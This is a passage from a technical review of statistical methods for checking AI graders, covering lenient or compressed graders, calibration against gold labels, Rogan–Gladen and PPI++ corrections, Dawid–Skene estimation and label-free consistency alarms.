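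Marginal reliability is a better check than simple repeatability, which Grader D would pass. If a grader's scores hardly vary, the model can't use them to separate the outputs, so the grader's marginal reliability is near zero.

Low reliability doesn't always mean a poor grader, though. The lowest reliabilities, 0.34 to 0.53, were for whether a dialogue response was understandable, a yes-or-no criterion. Even a flawless grader would score badly on a criterion that nearly every response meets. If quality follows a normal distribution, an error-free pass-or-fail verdict accounts for 64% of the variance in quality when half the outputs pass, but only 22% when 95% pass. A coarse scale can also lower reliability. When Choi and colleagues replaced the three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one, GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95. A seven-point scale didn't consistently improve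 it further. More detailed instructions made scores steadier across prompts but barely improved reliability.

High values also need caution because the four prompts were nearly identical. A grader that overrates long answers would do so with all four, and the model would count the shared error as quality.

The range comparison is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues describe ratios above 1 both as insensitivity and as exaggerating quality differences. Since the model puts each grader's quality estimates on a standard scale, a wide range means the grader reserves its highest or lowest score for unusual outputs, as compression would produce. But noisy ratings pull quality estimates towards the average, so the ratio could also exceed 1 because people's ratings are noisier than the AI graders'.

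They also compare the whole distribution of quality estimates with the human one, and suggest that a large difference can reveal leniency. This is doubtful, because if a grader became uniformly more lenient, its cut-points would move down but its quality estimates would stay the same, apart from information lost at the top of the scale.

Choi and colleagues warn against directly comparing the values of a and the cut-points between graders that use different categories. A grader that uses all five levels has four cut-points, while one that gives only 3s, 4s and 5s has two, and its scores don't show where the other two would be. They therefore compare quality estimates instead. The warning applies most to compressed graders, which are the ones a developer wants to find, so the developer still needs to count the categories each grader uses, as in the raw-score checks. Two of their prompts may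 have added to the problem. The summary prompt asks for ratings from 1 to 3 but specifies an output format of 1 to 5, and the dialogue prompt does the reverse on three criteria.

### Discrimination in pairwise choices

Uniform leniency cancels in pairwise scoring, so a model of pairwise choices needs no severity term. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring output i to output j depends only on the difference between their qualities, s_i − s_j. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend it with a separate parameter σ_k for each grader and call the result BT-σ:

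P(grader k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k))

Grader k's discrimination is 1/σ_k. The method estimates it together with the qualities, without human labels, from the probabilities each grader assigns to its two possible answers. It therefore works only with models whose probabilities are available. Qian and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove any preference for a position.

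They tested eight small open-weight graders on 100 news articles with 16 summaries each. The estimated discriminations correlated at 0.72 with the graders' measured quality, meaning how well each grader's rankings matched people's rankings. That is encouraging for a method that uses no labels, but with only eight graders the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.95. On dialogue responses the correlation was 0.67.

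Discrimination was more closely related to internal consistency. A grader is inconsistent if it prefers the first summary to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The correlation between 1/σ_k and freedom from such cycles was 0.90. But even a grader that always picks the longer summary would never produce a cycle. Confidence also affects σ_k. If two graders have the same preferences, the one that reports 99% confidence has a higher estimated discrimination than the one that reports 80%.

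Using the parameter improved the panel's rankings slightly. On the summaries, their average rank correlation with human scores was 0.45 when Qian and colleagues averaged the graders' probabilities, 0.49 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.505 with BT-σ. Most of the gain over averaging came from fitting one consistent ranking, which the ordinary model also does. The best single grader, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 alone, but nobody would know to choose it without labels.

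### An October 2026 model of individual verdicts

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use discrimination to judge whether a particular panel verdict is trustworthy. For a choice between answers A and B, they model each grader's probability of choosing A as

log-odds of A = a_j·q_i + b_j + condition effects + noise

Here q_i is the consensus preference on item i, a_j is grader j's discrimination, and b_j is grader j's general leaning towards A. The condition effects describe what happens when the answers swap places or the rubric changes. Because the model uses probabilities and not just verdicts, it can estimate the strength of a grader's response separately from the size of its noise.

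Each grader's probability, after correction for its leaning and the condition, implies a value for q_i. The consensus is close to an average of these values weighted by a_j², so a grader with a discrimination of 0.3 gets about one eleventh of the weight of a grader with a discrimination of 1. These weights match the information formula except that they ignore the noise estimates, so a grader with strong but erratic responses can have too much influence.

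Ba and colleagues combine three warning signs into a risk score: an evenly divided consensus, graders whose confidence doesn't match what the others predict, and sensitivity to conditions such as the order of the answers. They tested it on five benchmarks with panels of 5 to 17 graders. On average, the majority vote was wrong on 27% of all items, but on only 14.7% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The best simpler method, which selected half the items by the entropy of the panel's average probability, left 17.4% wrong. Even among items with the same grader-by-grader pattern of votes, the risk score separated wrong from right verdicts with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the best alternative. In one case, all the graders chose an answer that people had rejected, but the risk score was high because the model predicted that the panel's preference was very sensitive to answer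 order.

### When a shared bias looks like quality

Without gold labels, all these models infer quality from the graders' own scores, so discrimination means how strongly a grader responds to whatever the panel has in common. Suppose four graders check 100 answers, with 25 in each combination of correct or incorrect and long or short. Three graders approve every long answer, and the fourth approves every correct one.

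| Answers | Three graders | Fourth grader | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | Approve | Approve | 100% |
| Wrong and long | Approve | Reject | 75% |
| Correct and short | Reject | Approve | 25% |
| Wrong and short | Reject | Reject | 0% |

The fourth grader has a J of 1 against gold labels, and the other three have a J of 0. But if a model were fitted to the verdicts alone, its estimate of quality would track length, because length perfectly explains the verdicts of three graders. The model would give those three very high discrimination estimates and the fourth an estimate of zero. Weighting the panel by these estimates is worse than taking a plain average, which puts correct answers above wrong ones of the same length, because the weighted panel gives no weight to the only grader that can distinguish them.

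The image graders in Choi and colleagues' study come close to this situation. Their marginal reliabilities were 0.80 to 0.96, but the correlations between their scores and human ratings were near zero. They consistently measured something other than what people meant by image quality. Cong and colleagues' panel of small models is a milder case, since it separated news summaries very reliably but agreed poorly with people.

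The graders' consensus can also be right. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a Rasch model to the ratings of nine AI graders alone, and its ordering of social media comments by hatefulness had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the ordering from human ratings. The graders' scores would look orderly whether or not their consensus was right, so only outside evidence can show whether it is.

People who build these models know this limitation well. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which uses nearly the same formula as BT-σ, defines discrimination relative to the ranking that the model has learned, "not as a measure of objective correctness". Ba and colleagues caution that a low risk score is no guarantee when graders share errors, and Qian and colleagues that labels are necessary to tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.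 But according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), users report corrections for bias as if the data had determined their size, which the graders' verdicts alone cannot always do. If the analyst fixes quality at trusted human values, however, the same parameter a does measure response to real quality.

### The Rasch objection

Supporters of Rasch measurement object to free discrimination parameters even when the labels are good. Their main reason is invariance, the requirement that a comparison between two graders shouldn't depend on which outputs they happened to score. For example, if one grader has a = 1 and b = 0 and another has a = 0.3 and b = −1, the first approves an output of quality −2 12% of the time and one of quality 2 88% of the time, while the second approves them 43% and 71% of the time. The second is more lenient on bad outputs and stricter on good ones, so neither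 is more lenient in general, even though the second has the lower b.

This is why Sachdeva and Boudol would investigate poor fit instead of changing the model. The example with long answers adds a practical reason to keep the Rasch model. With a complete table of scores, it counts all graders equally, so graders in the majority don't get extra weight for agreeing with each other.

The reply is that graders do differ in discrimination, whatever the model assumes. Mignemi and colleagues consider equal consistency potentially unrealistic, and Uto and Ueno's data support them, with estimates ranging from 0.46 to 1.76 among the ordinary markers. If one grader has a discrimination of 0.3 and another has 1, a model that treats them as equal will give their scores the same weight, even though the first grader's scores are less informative. Fit statistics may reveal the problem, but as the conflicting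 advice on infit shows, they don't reliably distinguish compression from precision.

The case for a free discrimination parameter is stronger for finding weak graders than for scoring outputs. The parameter directly estimates how well each grader separates good outputs from bad ones, with a margin of error, and the crossing curves in the example correctly describe how the two graders behave. Using the same estimates to weight the graders' scores is riskier, because graders who share a bias with most of the panel get more weight. A developer can use the freer model to decide which graders to investigate, check those graders against gold labels, drop any that fail, and weight the rest equally.

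## How do gold labels expose and correct a lenient grader?

Gold labels reveal leniency only if the calibration set, the outputs with gold labels, contains enough invalid outputs. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the selective grader's specificity, which is 0.25, to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. With m₀ invalid outputs, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.25 × 0.75 / m₀), and 1.96 standard errors equal ten points when m₀ is about 72. A random sample needs about 960 gold labels to include 72 invalid outputs if 7.5% of outputs are invalid, but only 144 if half are.

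Many calibration sets are much smaller. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which tests AI graders of regulatory compliance, has at most ten gold-labelled cases per criterion and puts the uncertainty at about 30 points either way. Arawjo warns that perfect agreement on 30 outputs "raises more questions than it answers". One reason is that if 7.5% of outputs are invalid, a random sample of 30 has about a 10% chance of containing none, and a grader that approves everything would then agree with every label.

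A larger set can have the same gap. *KG2Cypher* (2026), a pipeline for building systems that turn questions into database queries, checks its graders against 200 human-annotated samples, measuring their average error, how often they come within one point of the human score, and their "catch rate" on samples where people deducted points. The completeness grader passed with no error, but its catch rate is blank, presumably because people had deducted no points for completeness. If so, a grader that gave every sample full marks would also have passed.

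### Known-bad outputs

Detecting a grader that approves everything takes far fewer labels than measuring specificity precisely. The developer can add a few outputs with known faults to a normal batch and see whether the grader rejects any. The table gives the probability that the grader approves all of them.

| Specificity | 5 bad outputs | 10 bad outputs | 20 bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
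| 0.25 | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Five bad outputs are almost enough to distinguish a grader that approves everything from one with a specificity of 0.8. They aren't enough to distinguish the grader that approves everything from the selective grader, which approves all five about a quarter of the time. But a developer who sees all five approved has good reason to stop relying on the grader and collect more labels.

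Planted faults are often easier to spot than natural ones, so the two kinds need separate counts.

### Finding invalid outputs without biasing the estimate

Oversampling the outputs that a grader rejected makes a lenient grader look much better than it is. Evaluators may do this to find more natural failures, which are rare when most outputs are valid. Of the 4,000 outputs in the earlier example, the selective grader approved 3,777 and rejected 223. If experts label 100 outputs from each group, they will find about 34 invalid outputs among the rejected ones and six among the approved ones. The grader then seems to have caught 34 of the 40 invalid outputs, a specificity of 0.85 instead of 0.25. Its apparent sensitivity falls from 0.96 to 0.59, and its apparent J doubles to 0.44.

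Weighting each labelled output by the number of outputs it represents, 2.23 for a rejection and 37.77 for an approval, returns the estimates to 0.25 and 0.96. They are still imprecise because they depend heavily on the six invalid outputs among the approvals. A better source of failures is one that doesn't depend on the grader, such as failed unit tests, user complaints or the outputs of a weaker model.

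Other AI graders can only partly replace gold labels. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning in models that handle images and text, used three models to choose 2,500 responses for people to label. The models had predicted faults in about 70% of these responses. This selection provides plenty of failures but under-represents faults that all three models miss, which a similar grader is also likely to miss.

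*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) compares a production grader's verdicts on database queries with the consensus of two authors. Kappa was 0.04 on 234 queries that the grader had flagged as faulty and 0.42 on 200 random ones. The paper interprets the first figure as chance-level performance on hard cases, but much of it may be an artefact, because a grader's kappa is zero on any set in which it has flagged every query. The advice to report both sets is still sound, since the random set shows how the grader does in ordinary use and the flagged set shows what kinds of mistakes it makes.

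Developers can reuse gold labels for every grader, since the labels describe the outputs. But if they also use the labels to revise a grader's prompt, choose between graders or fit weights for a panel, they need a separate set for the final measurement. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that each grader added to a panel may bring information but also uses up some of the capacity of the calibration and validation labels. *TAG* (2026), which tunes graders' prompts on expert-labelled examples, recommends preserving the expert's pattern of acceptances and rejections instead of just maximising accuracy, because a grader can often maximise accuracy by approving everything.

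### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the developer knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it's possible to work back from the raw pass rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. The raw pass rate p equals (1 − specificity) + J·x, where x is the true share of valid outputs, and solving for x gives

x = (p + specificity − 1) / J

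For the selective grader, a raw pass rate of 95% corrects to (0.95 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, or 95%, and a raw rate of 93% corrects to 86%. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies differences in the raw rate, including random error, by almost five, so a difference of two points becomes one of nearly ten. The grader's raw pass rate should lie between 75% and 96%. If sampling error takes it to 97%, the formula gives 105%, and the usual practice is to report 100%. For a grader that approves everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the corrected rate is undefined.

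*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a confidence interval based on this variance:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)²·s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + x²·s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the AI grader has scored, s₀ and s₁ are its specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of invalid and valid outputs in the calibration set. Scoring more outputs with the grader shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of gold labels. J² divides all three terms, so halving J quadruples the variance. In simulations of a grader with specificity 0.7 and sensitivity 0.9, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the point where the raw and true rates coincide.

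The paper estimates that this grader needs about 200 gold labels for an interval narrower than ten points when the raw pass rate is 30%. That example is unusually favourable because 30% is also the grader's false positive rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the negative half of the interval is cut off. At a raw rate of 50%, the same formula gives about 880 labels, split equally between valid and invalid outputs.

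A better split can reduce the number somewhat. The paper's method starts with a pilot of about ten valid and ten invalid outputs, then divides the remaining labels so that

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(false positive rate / false negative rate) × m₁

The rule assumes that the grader is nearly perfect, and it can fail when the grader is lenient. Suppose half of all outputs are invalid and the selective grader passes 85.5% of all outputs. Because the pass rate is high, the rule treats invalid outputs as rare and assigns them 85 of 200 labels. Directly minimising the variance formula assigns them about 138. The rule's interval is 13% longer than the best possible one and 6% longer than the interval from an equal split. Using the full formula and the corrected pass rate is therefore safer with a lenient grader.

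The best split of gold labels between valid and invalid outputs also depends on the purpose. If 92.5% of outputs are valid (x = 0.925), uncertainty about sensitivity affects the corrected pass rate more than uncertainty about specificity does, because x² is much larger than (1 − x)². The best split for estimating the pass rate therefore has about 30 invalid outputs in 200, while measuring the grader's leniency to within ten points requires 72.

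### When the correction makes things worse

A developer with 200 gold labels could ignore the AI grader and report the share of those outputs that are valid. The correction is worth using only if it is more precise than this simple estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are valid, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 0.85 (J above 0.71). None of seven graders met the condition when used to estimate one model's win rate on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval.

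The correction can improve or worsen a ranking. The paper compared six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena over 100 random splits of the data, using 10% of the human labels for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the raw win rates never ranked all six models in the correct order, while the corrected rates did in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates gave the correct order in 86 splits and the corrected rates in only 46, because the correction added more error from noise than it removed from bias. When 40% of the labels were used for calibration, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too. The corrected rates gave the correct order in 75 splits, compared with 61 for the raw rates.

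The same idea extends to graded scores. The developer estimates how often the grader gives each score to outputs of each true level, arranges these rates in a matrix and inverts it. In a simulation with six levels and a grader that favoured the middle ones, the correction lowered the estimated number of "weak accept" papers from 312 to 265, closer to the true number of 250. But the developer must estimate 30 rates for six levels, compared with two for a pass-or-fail grader. The matrix must also be invertible. Grader C gives a 4 to answers of quality 1, 2 and 3, so three columns of its matrix are identical, and the correction cannot recover how many answers belong to each of those levels.

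A small set of gold labels is more useful when a grader's severity is off by a fixed amount. In Sunkavalli's study, the first ten anchor essays brought most of the gain. Jain and colleagues instead use their gold labels to fit a regression that estimates each grader's bias.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach begins with the gold labels and uses the AI grader only to refine the estimate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version that most of this literature now uses. For pass rates it is

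estimate = valid share of the gold-labelled outputs + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other outputs − grader's pass rate on the gold-labelled outputs)

The term in brackets shows whether the gold-labelled sample happened to contain unusually good or bad outputs. Suppose 92.5% of 200 gold-labelled outputs are valid. The selective grader approves 95% of them but only 94% of 4,000 others, so the sample was probably slightly better than average. With λ at 0.28, the estimate becomes 92.5 + 0.28 × (94 − 95), or 92.2%.

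The original method, prediction-powered inference, always sets λ to 1. PPI++ sets it according to how closely the grader's verdicts follow the gold labels. With plenty of unlabelled outputs, the best λ is the covariance of the verdicts and labels divided by the variance of the verdicts. As J approaches zero, λ does too, and the estimate comes to rely only on the gold labels.

The table compares the methods' typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the variance formulas for 200 random gold labels and 4,000 other outputs. It includes a better grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90.

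| Method | Selective grader, 92.5% valid | Selective grader, 50% valid | Better grader, 92.5% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 2.0 | 35.5 | 3.9 |
| Gold labels alone | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.7 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| PPI++, best λ | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

The selective grader's raw pass rate is accurate at 92.5% valid only because its false passes and false fails nearly cancel. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias but is about four times less precise than the gold labels it relies on. PPI++ has the smallest error in every column, but with the selective grader it hardly improves on gold labels alone. At 92.5% valid, that grader's 4,000 verdicts reduce error about as much as 12 extra gold labels would, compared with about 180 for the better grader's verdicts.

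Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds generally for pass-or-fail verdicts in large samples. PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest possible variance, PPI comes next, and Rogan–Gladen is last unless the grader is perfect. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

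They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and 10% of the votes as gold labels. The graders' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The average interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the range from 0 to 1. But the 41 to 49 gold labels alone would give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula, so these widths are no evidence that either AI grader saved any human labelling.

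PPI++ can do worse than using gold labels alone when those labels are scarce, because it has to estimate λ from the same labels and errors in λ add noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that Angelopoulos and colleagues' description of the method as "essentially never worse" is true only in large samples. For normally distributed scores, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between grader and gold labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is now the number of gold labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. Pass-or-fail verdicts have a more complicated threshold, but the formula suggests that the selective grader, whose correlation is 0.24 at 92.5% valid, would not help with only 20 labels. Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate also tends to make the confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels in two fixes this but raises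 the threshold.

PPI++ also needs the gold-labelled outputs to be a random sample, or weighted to match one. Suppose 92.5% of all outputs are valid, but the developer has added invalid outputs to the calibration set until they make up half of it. Plain PPI would then estimate 50 + (94.4 − 85.5), or 58.9%, where 94.4% and 85.5% are the grader's pass rates on all outputs and on the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen would still give 92.5%, because it takes only the two error rates from the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers Rogan–Gladen for this reason. A practical compromise is to keep a random sample for estimating the pass rate with PPI++, and a separate collection of invalid outputs for measuring specificity.

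### Corrections cannot add information

With unlimited AI verdicts, the best possible correction multiplies the effective number of gold labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the gold labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which multiplied the effective number by about 1.5 in simulations. If ρ is zero, the correction doesn't increase the effective number, however many outputs the grader scores.

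Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a stricter limit for new models in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). If the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of its pass-or-fail verdicts can more than double the value of the gold labels. In their tests, larger savings appeared only when the strongest models of the time graded much weaker ones. A developer evaluating a new frontier model with an older grader should therefore expect to need at least half as many gold labels as they would without the grader.

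In the extreme case, where a grader approves everything, Rogan–Gladen gives no estimate. PPI++ returns the gold-label average, because the grader's two pass rates are both 100% and their difference is zero. Correcting a known bias does not restore information missing from the grader's verdicts.

Correcting the pass rate doesn't identify the bad outputs either. In the 92.5% example, most of the selective grader's rejections are mistakes, so a developer may accurately estimate that 300 of 4,000 outputs are bad and still have little idea which ones.

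### Sharing calibration between models

A developer comparing two models might label only one model's outputs, estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from them, and apply those estimates to both models. This halves the labelling and is valid if the grader has the same error rates on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the error rates differ.

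Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the gold labels. A third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing. On biology, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Most of the difference was in sensitivity, because it approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

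Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on the test questions.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, same total number of labels as the Qwen-only correction | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |
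| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 |

The raw pass rates put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error worse. With shared error rates, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so Qwen's J of 0.38 turned a gap of −12.7 into about −33. The correction treated the whole gap as a difference in accuracy that the grader had understated, but the gap came from the grader rejecting Gemma's correct answers. The correction's confidence interval does not account for this, so the result looks like strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

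Calibrating separately for each model removed the false certainty, but J was near zero for Gemma, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and both PPI++ intervals missed the true value. When the grader is this weak, PPI++ depends almost entirely on the gold labels, so an unrepresentative split between calibration and test questions may explain the overestimate.

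Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. This check gave a clear warning on biology, where the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13, but not on mathematics. There, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 when grading Gemma and 0.52 when grading Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. An interval for the difference in J that includes zero may just mean there were too few labels to detect a difference that matters.

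Switching to PPI++ doesn't make it safe to share a calibration set between models. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ is calibrated on another model, avoiding bias requires setting λ to 1/J, which turns the method into the Rogan–Gladen correction. Checking whether two models can share a calibration set requires gold labels for both, which cancels much of the labeling saved by sharing. Sharing makes the most sense for repeated comparisons of models on which the grader has already shown similar error rates. Close contests are the least suitable case.

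### Errors and disagreement in the gold labels

All these methods treat the gold labels as correct. When invalid outputs are rare, even a small error rate among the experts can make a good grader look lenient. Suppose 3,700 of 4,000 outputs are valid and an expert mislabels 2% of each kind. The expert will call 74 valid outputs invalid and correctly identify 294 of the 300 invalid ones, so about a fifth of the 368 outputs labelled invalid are actually valid. A perfect grader would approve those 74, so its measured specificity would be only 0.80.

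The same errors have less effect on a weak grader's measured specificity. The selective grader's would fall from 0.25 to 0.21, and a grader that approves everything would still score zero. Noisy gold labels are thus good enough to detect indiscriminate approval but can badly understate how much better a good grader is. A second expert with the same error rate, working independently, would have a measured specificity of 0.79 against the first expert's labels, so 0.79 is a fairer target for an AI grader than 1.

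One way to find mistakes in the gold labels is to recheck the outputs on which the grader and the expert disagree. This finds many mistakes with little work, but it can only move the labels towards the grader's verdicts, because nobody rechecks the outputs that both got wrong. If a persuasive but false answer fools both, the measured specificity will be too high. Developers can estimate how common such errors are by also rechecking a random sample of the outputs on which the two agree. Planted faults also help, because the developer knows what is wrong with the output without relying on an expert's opinion.

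Sometimes the experts disagree because the question has no single right answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that any disagreement has been resolved beforehand, and suggests that for subjective questions the target may have to be the distribution of human judgments. For example, if 60% of qualified people would accept an answer, a majority vote records it as valid, so a grader that rejects it gets the same penalty as one that rejects an answer everyone accepts. Keeping each expert's label separate lets the developer measure specificity on the outputs that all the experts reject, where approval is hardest to defend. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert ratings remain the standard in areas that require normative judgment, such as safety and mental health, and that these areas most need human oversight.

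## Can a weak grader be found without gold labels?

A developer can sometimes find a weak grader by checking how the graders on a panel agree, provided that they make their mistakes independently. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two graders that approve nearly everything agree on nearly everything. The useful question is whether they agree more often than their approval rates alone would produce, which the covariance of their verdicts measures:

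covariance = share of outputs both approve − (first approval rate × second approval rate)

Suppose that the two graders' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, so a mistake by one on an invalid output doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Among valid outputs, the share that both approve is then the product of their sensitivities, and among invalid outputs it is the product of their false positive rates. Subtracting the product of the overall approval rates leaves

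covariance = x(1 − x)·J₁·J₂

where x is again the share of valid outputs. A grader that approves everything has a J of zero, so its covariance with every other grader is zero.

Suppose a panel has two good graders, each with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 (J = 0.7), plus the selective grader (J = 0.21), and 80% of outputs are valid. The good graders have a covariance of 0.078 with each other, and each has a covariance of 0.024 with the selective grader. Dividing the second covariance by the first gives 0.3, which is also the ratio of the J values (0.21 / 0.7). The developer can therefore learn how weak the selective grader is relative to the good ones without gold labels.

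Multiplying a grader's two covariances and dividing by the covariance of the other two graders gives x(1 − x)·J². The square root of this is 0.28 for each good grader and 0.084 for the selective one, and dividing it by √(x(1 − x)), here 0.4, gives the absolute value of each grader's J. Even if x is unknown, the selective grader's J must lie between 0.17 and 0.30, because √(x(1 − x)) can't exceed 0.5 and no grader's J can exceed 1.

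These figures ignore sampling error. The covariance between the selective grader and a good one reaches twice its standard error at about 170 outputs when 80% are valid, and at about 500 when 92.5% are. Unlabelled outputs are easy to collect, so needing this many is rarely an obstacle.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method for estimating sensitivity and specificity from verdicts alone is older than AI graders. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often clinicians made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answer. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the procedure is:

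1. Give each output a provisional probability of being valid, usually the share of graders that approved it.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional gold labels. An output with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a valid output and 0.3 of an invalid one. Calculate x and each grader's sensitivity and specificity from these counts.
3. Recalculate each output's probability of being valid with Bayes' rule, x·a / (x·a + (1 − x)·b). Here a is the probability of the graders' verdicts if the output is valid, and b is their probability if it is invalid.
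4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the two good graders reject an output and the selective one approves it. The output's starting probability is 1/3. With the correct error rates, a is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.96 and b is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, so the probability falls to 7%. A grader that approves everything contributes a factor of 1 to both a and b, so its verdicts have no effect after the first step.

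*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) uses the model to find paid annotators who don't look at what they label. It defines a spammer as an annotator whose J is zero and scores annotators by J², because an annotator with a strongly negative J is informative once someone reverses the labels. The algorithm pulls each annotator's J towards zero with a strength estimated from the data, removes the annotators with the strongest pull, and re-estimates the labels from the rest.

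The repeated steps can settle on a poor solution if the starting guess is bad. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gets a better start from the covariances, arranged in a square table with one row and one column per grader. Under independence, each off-diagonal entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, and those numbers are proportional to the graders' Js. After a correction to the diagonal, the table's leading eigenvector recovers these numbers and also supplies weights for a vote. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) uses a related spectral estimate to start the Dawid–Skene procedure and proves that the combination reaches the best possible accuracy.

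One way to correct the diagonal of the covariance matrix is to take logarithms of the covariances, but this fails when a grader's covariances are all zero. Some developers remove such graders first. *VoirDire* (2026), for example, drops graders with constant scores before combining the rest.

On a scale with K levels, the Dawid–Skene model needs a K × K table of rates for each grader, which has 20 free numbers when there are five levels. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces the table with a graded response model, which needs only five numbers per grader, a discrimination and four cut-points. Ahn proves that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many outputs to match the graded response model's accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold. On three benchmarks, AGORA's combined scores also correlated better with human ratings than those of the other methods tested.

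### What these methods assume

Two graders aren't enough, because their covariance gives only the product of their Js. With three, there are eight possible patterns of approval and rejection, whose shares must add up to 1. That leaves seven independent figures, exactly enough to estimate x, three sensitivities and three specificities. All three graders must carry some information, because if one approves everything, only the covariance between the other two is left to work with.

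Most graders must also be better than chance. Swapping the labels "valid" and "invalid" and reversing the sign of every J would leave the expected verdicts unchanged, so the data can't distinguish a panel of good graders from one that is systematically wrong. Parisi and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that most graders beat chance. Ba and colleagues, who used Dawid–Skene as a comparison method, chose the labeling that agreed with the majority vote.

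Independent errors are the hardest condition to meet, though a panel of four allows a partial check. If errors are independent, the covariance of graders 1 and 2 times that of 3 and 4 should equal the covariance of 1 and 3 times that of 2 and 4. A clear difference shows that some errors are linked. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) derives an alarm for correlated errors that needs only three classifiers, but its example shows that plausible estimates can still be wrong. One class made up 40% of the items, but the method that assumes independence estimated its share at 21%, while a simple majority vote gave 45%.

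### No-knowledge alarms

A different approach relies only on logical consistency, with no assumption about independence. If two graders disagree about an output, they can't both be right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this to standards below perfect accuracy. The developer sets a minimum accuracy for each kind of verdict, and a program checks every possible count of each verdict in the unknown answer key. If no answer key would let all the graders meet the standard, at least one of them is failing it.

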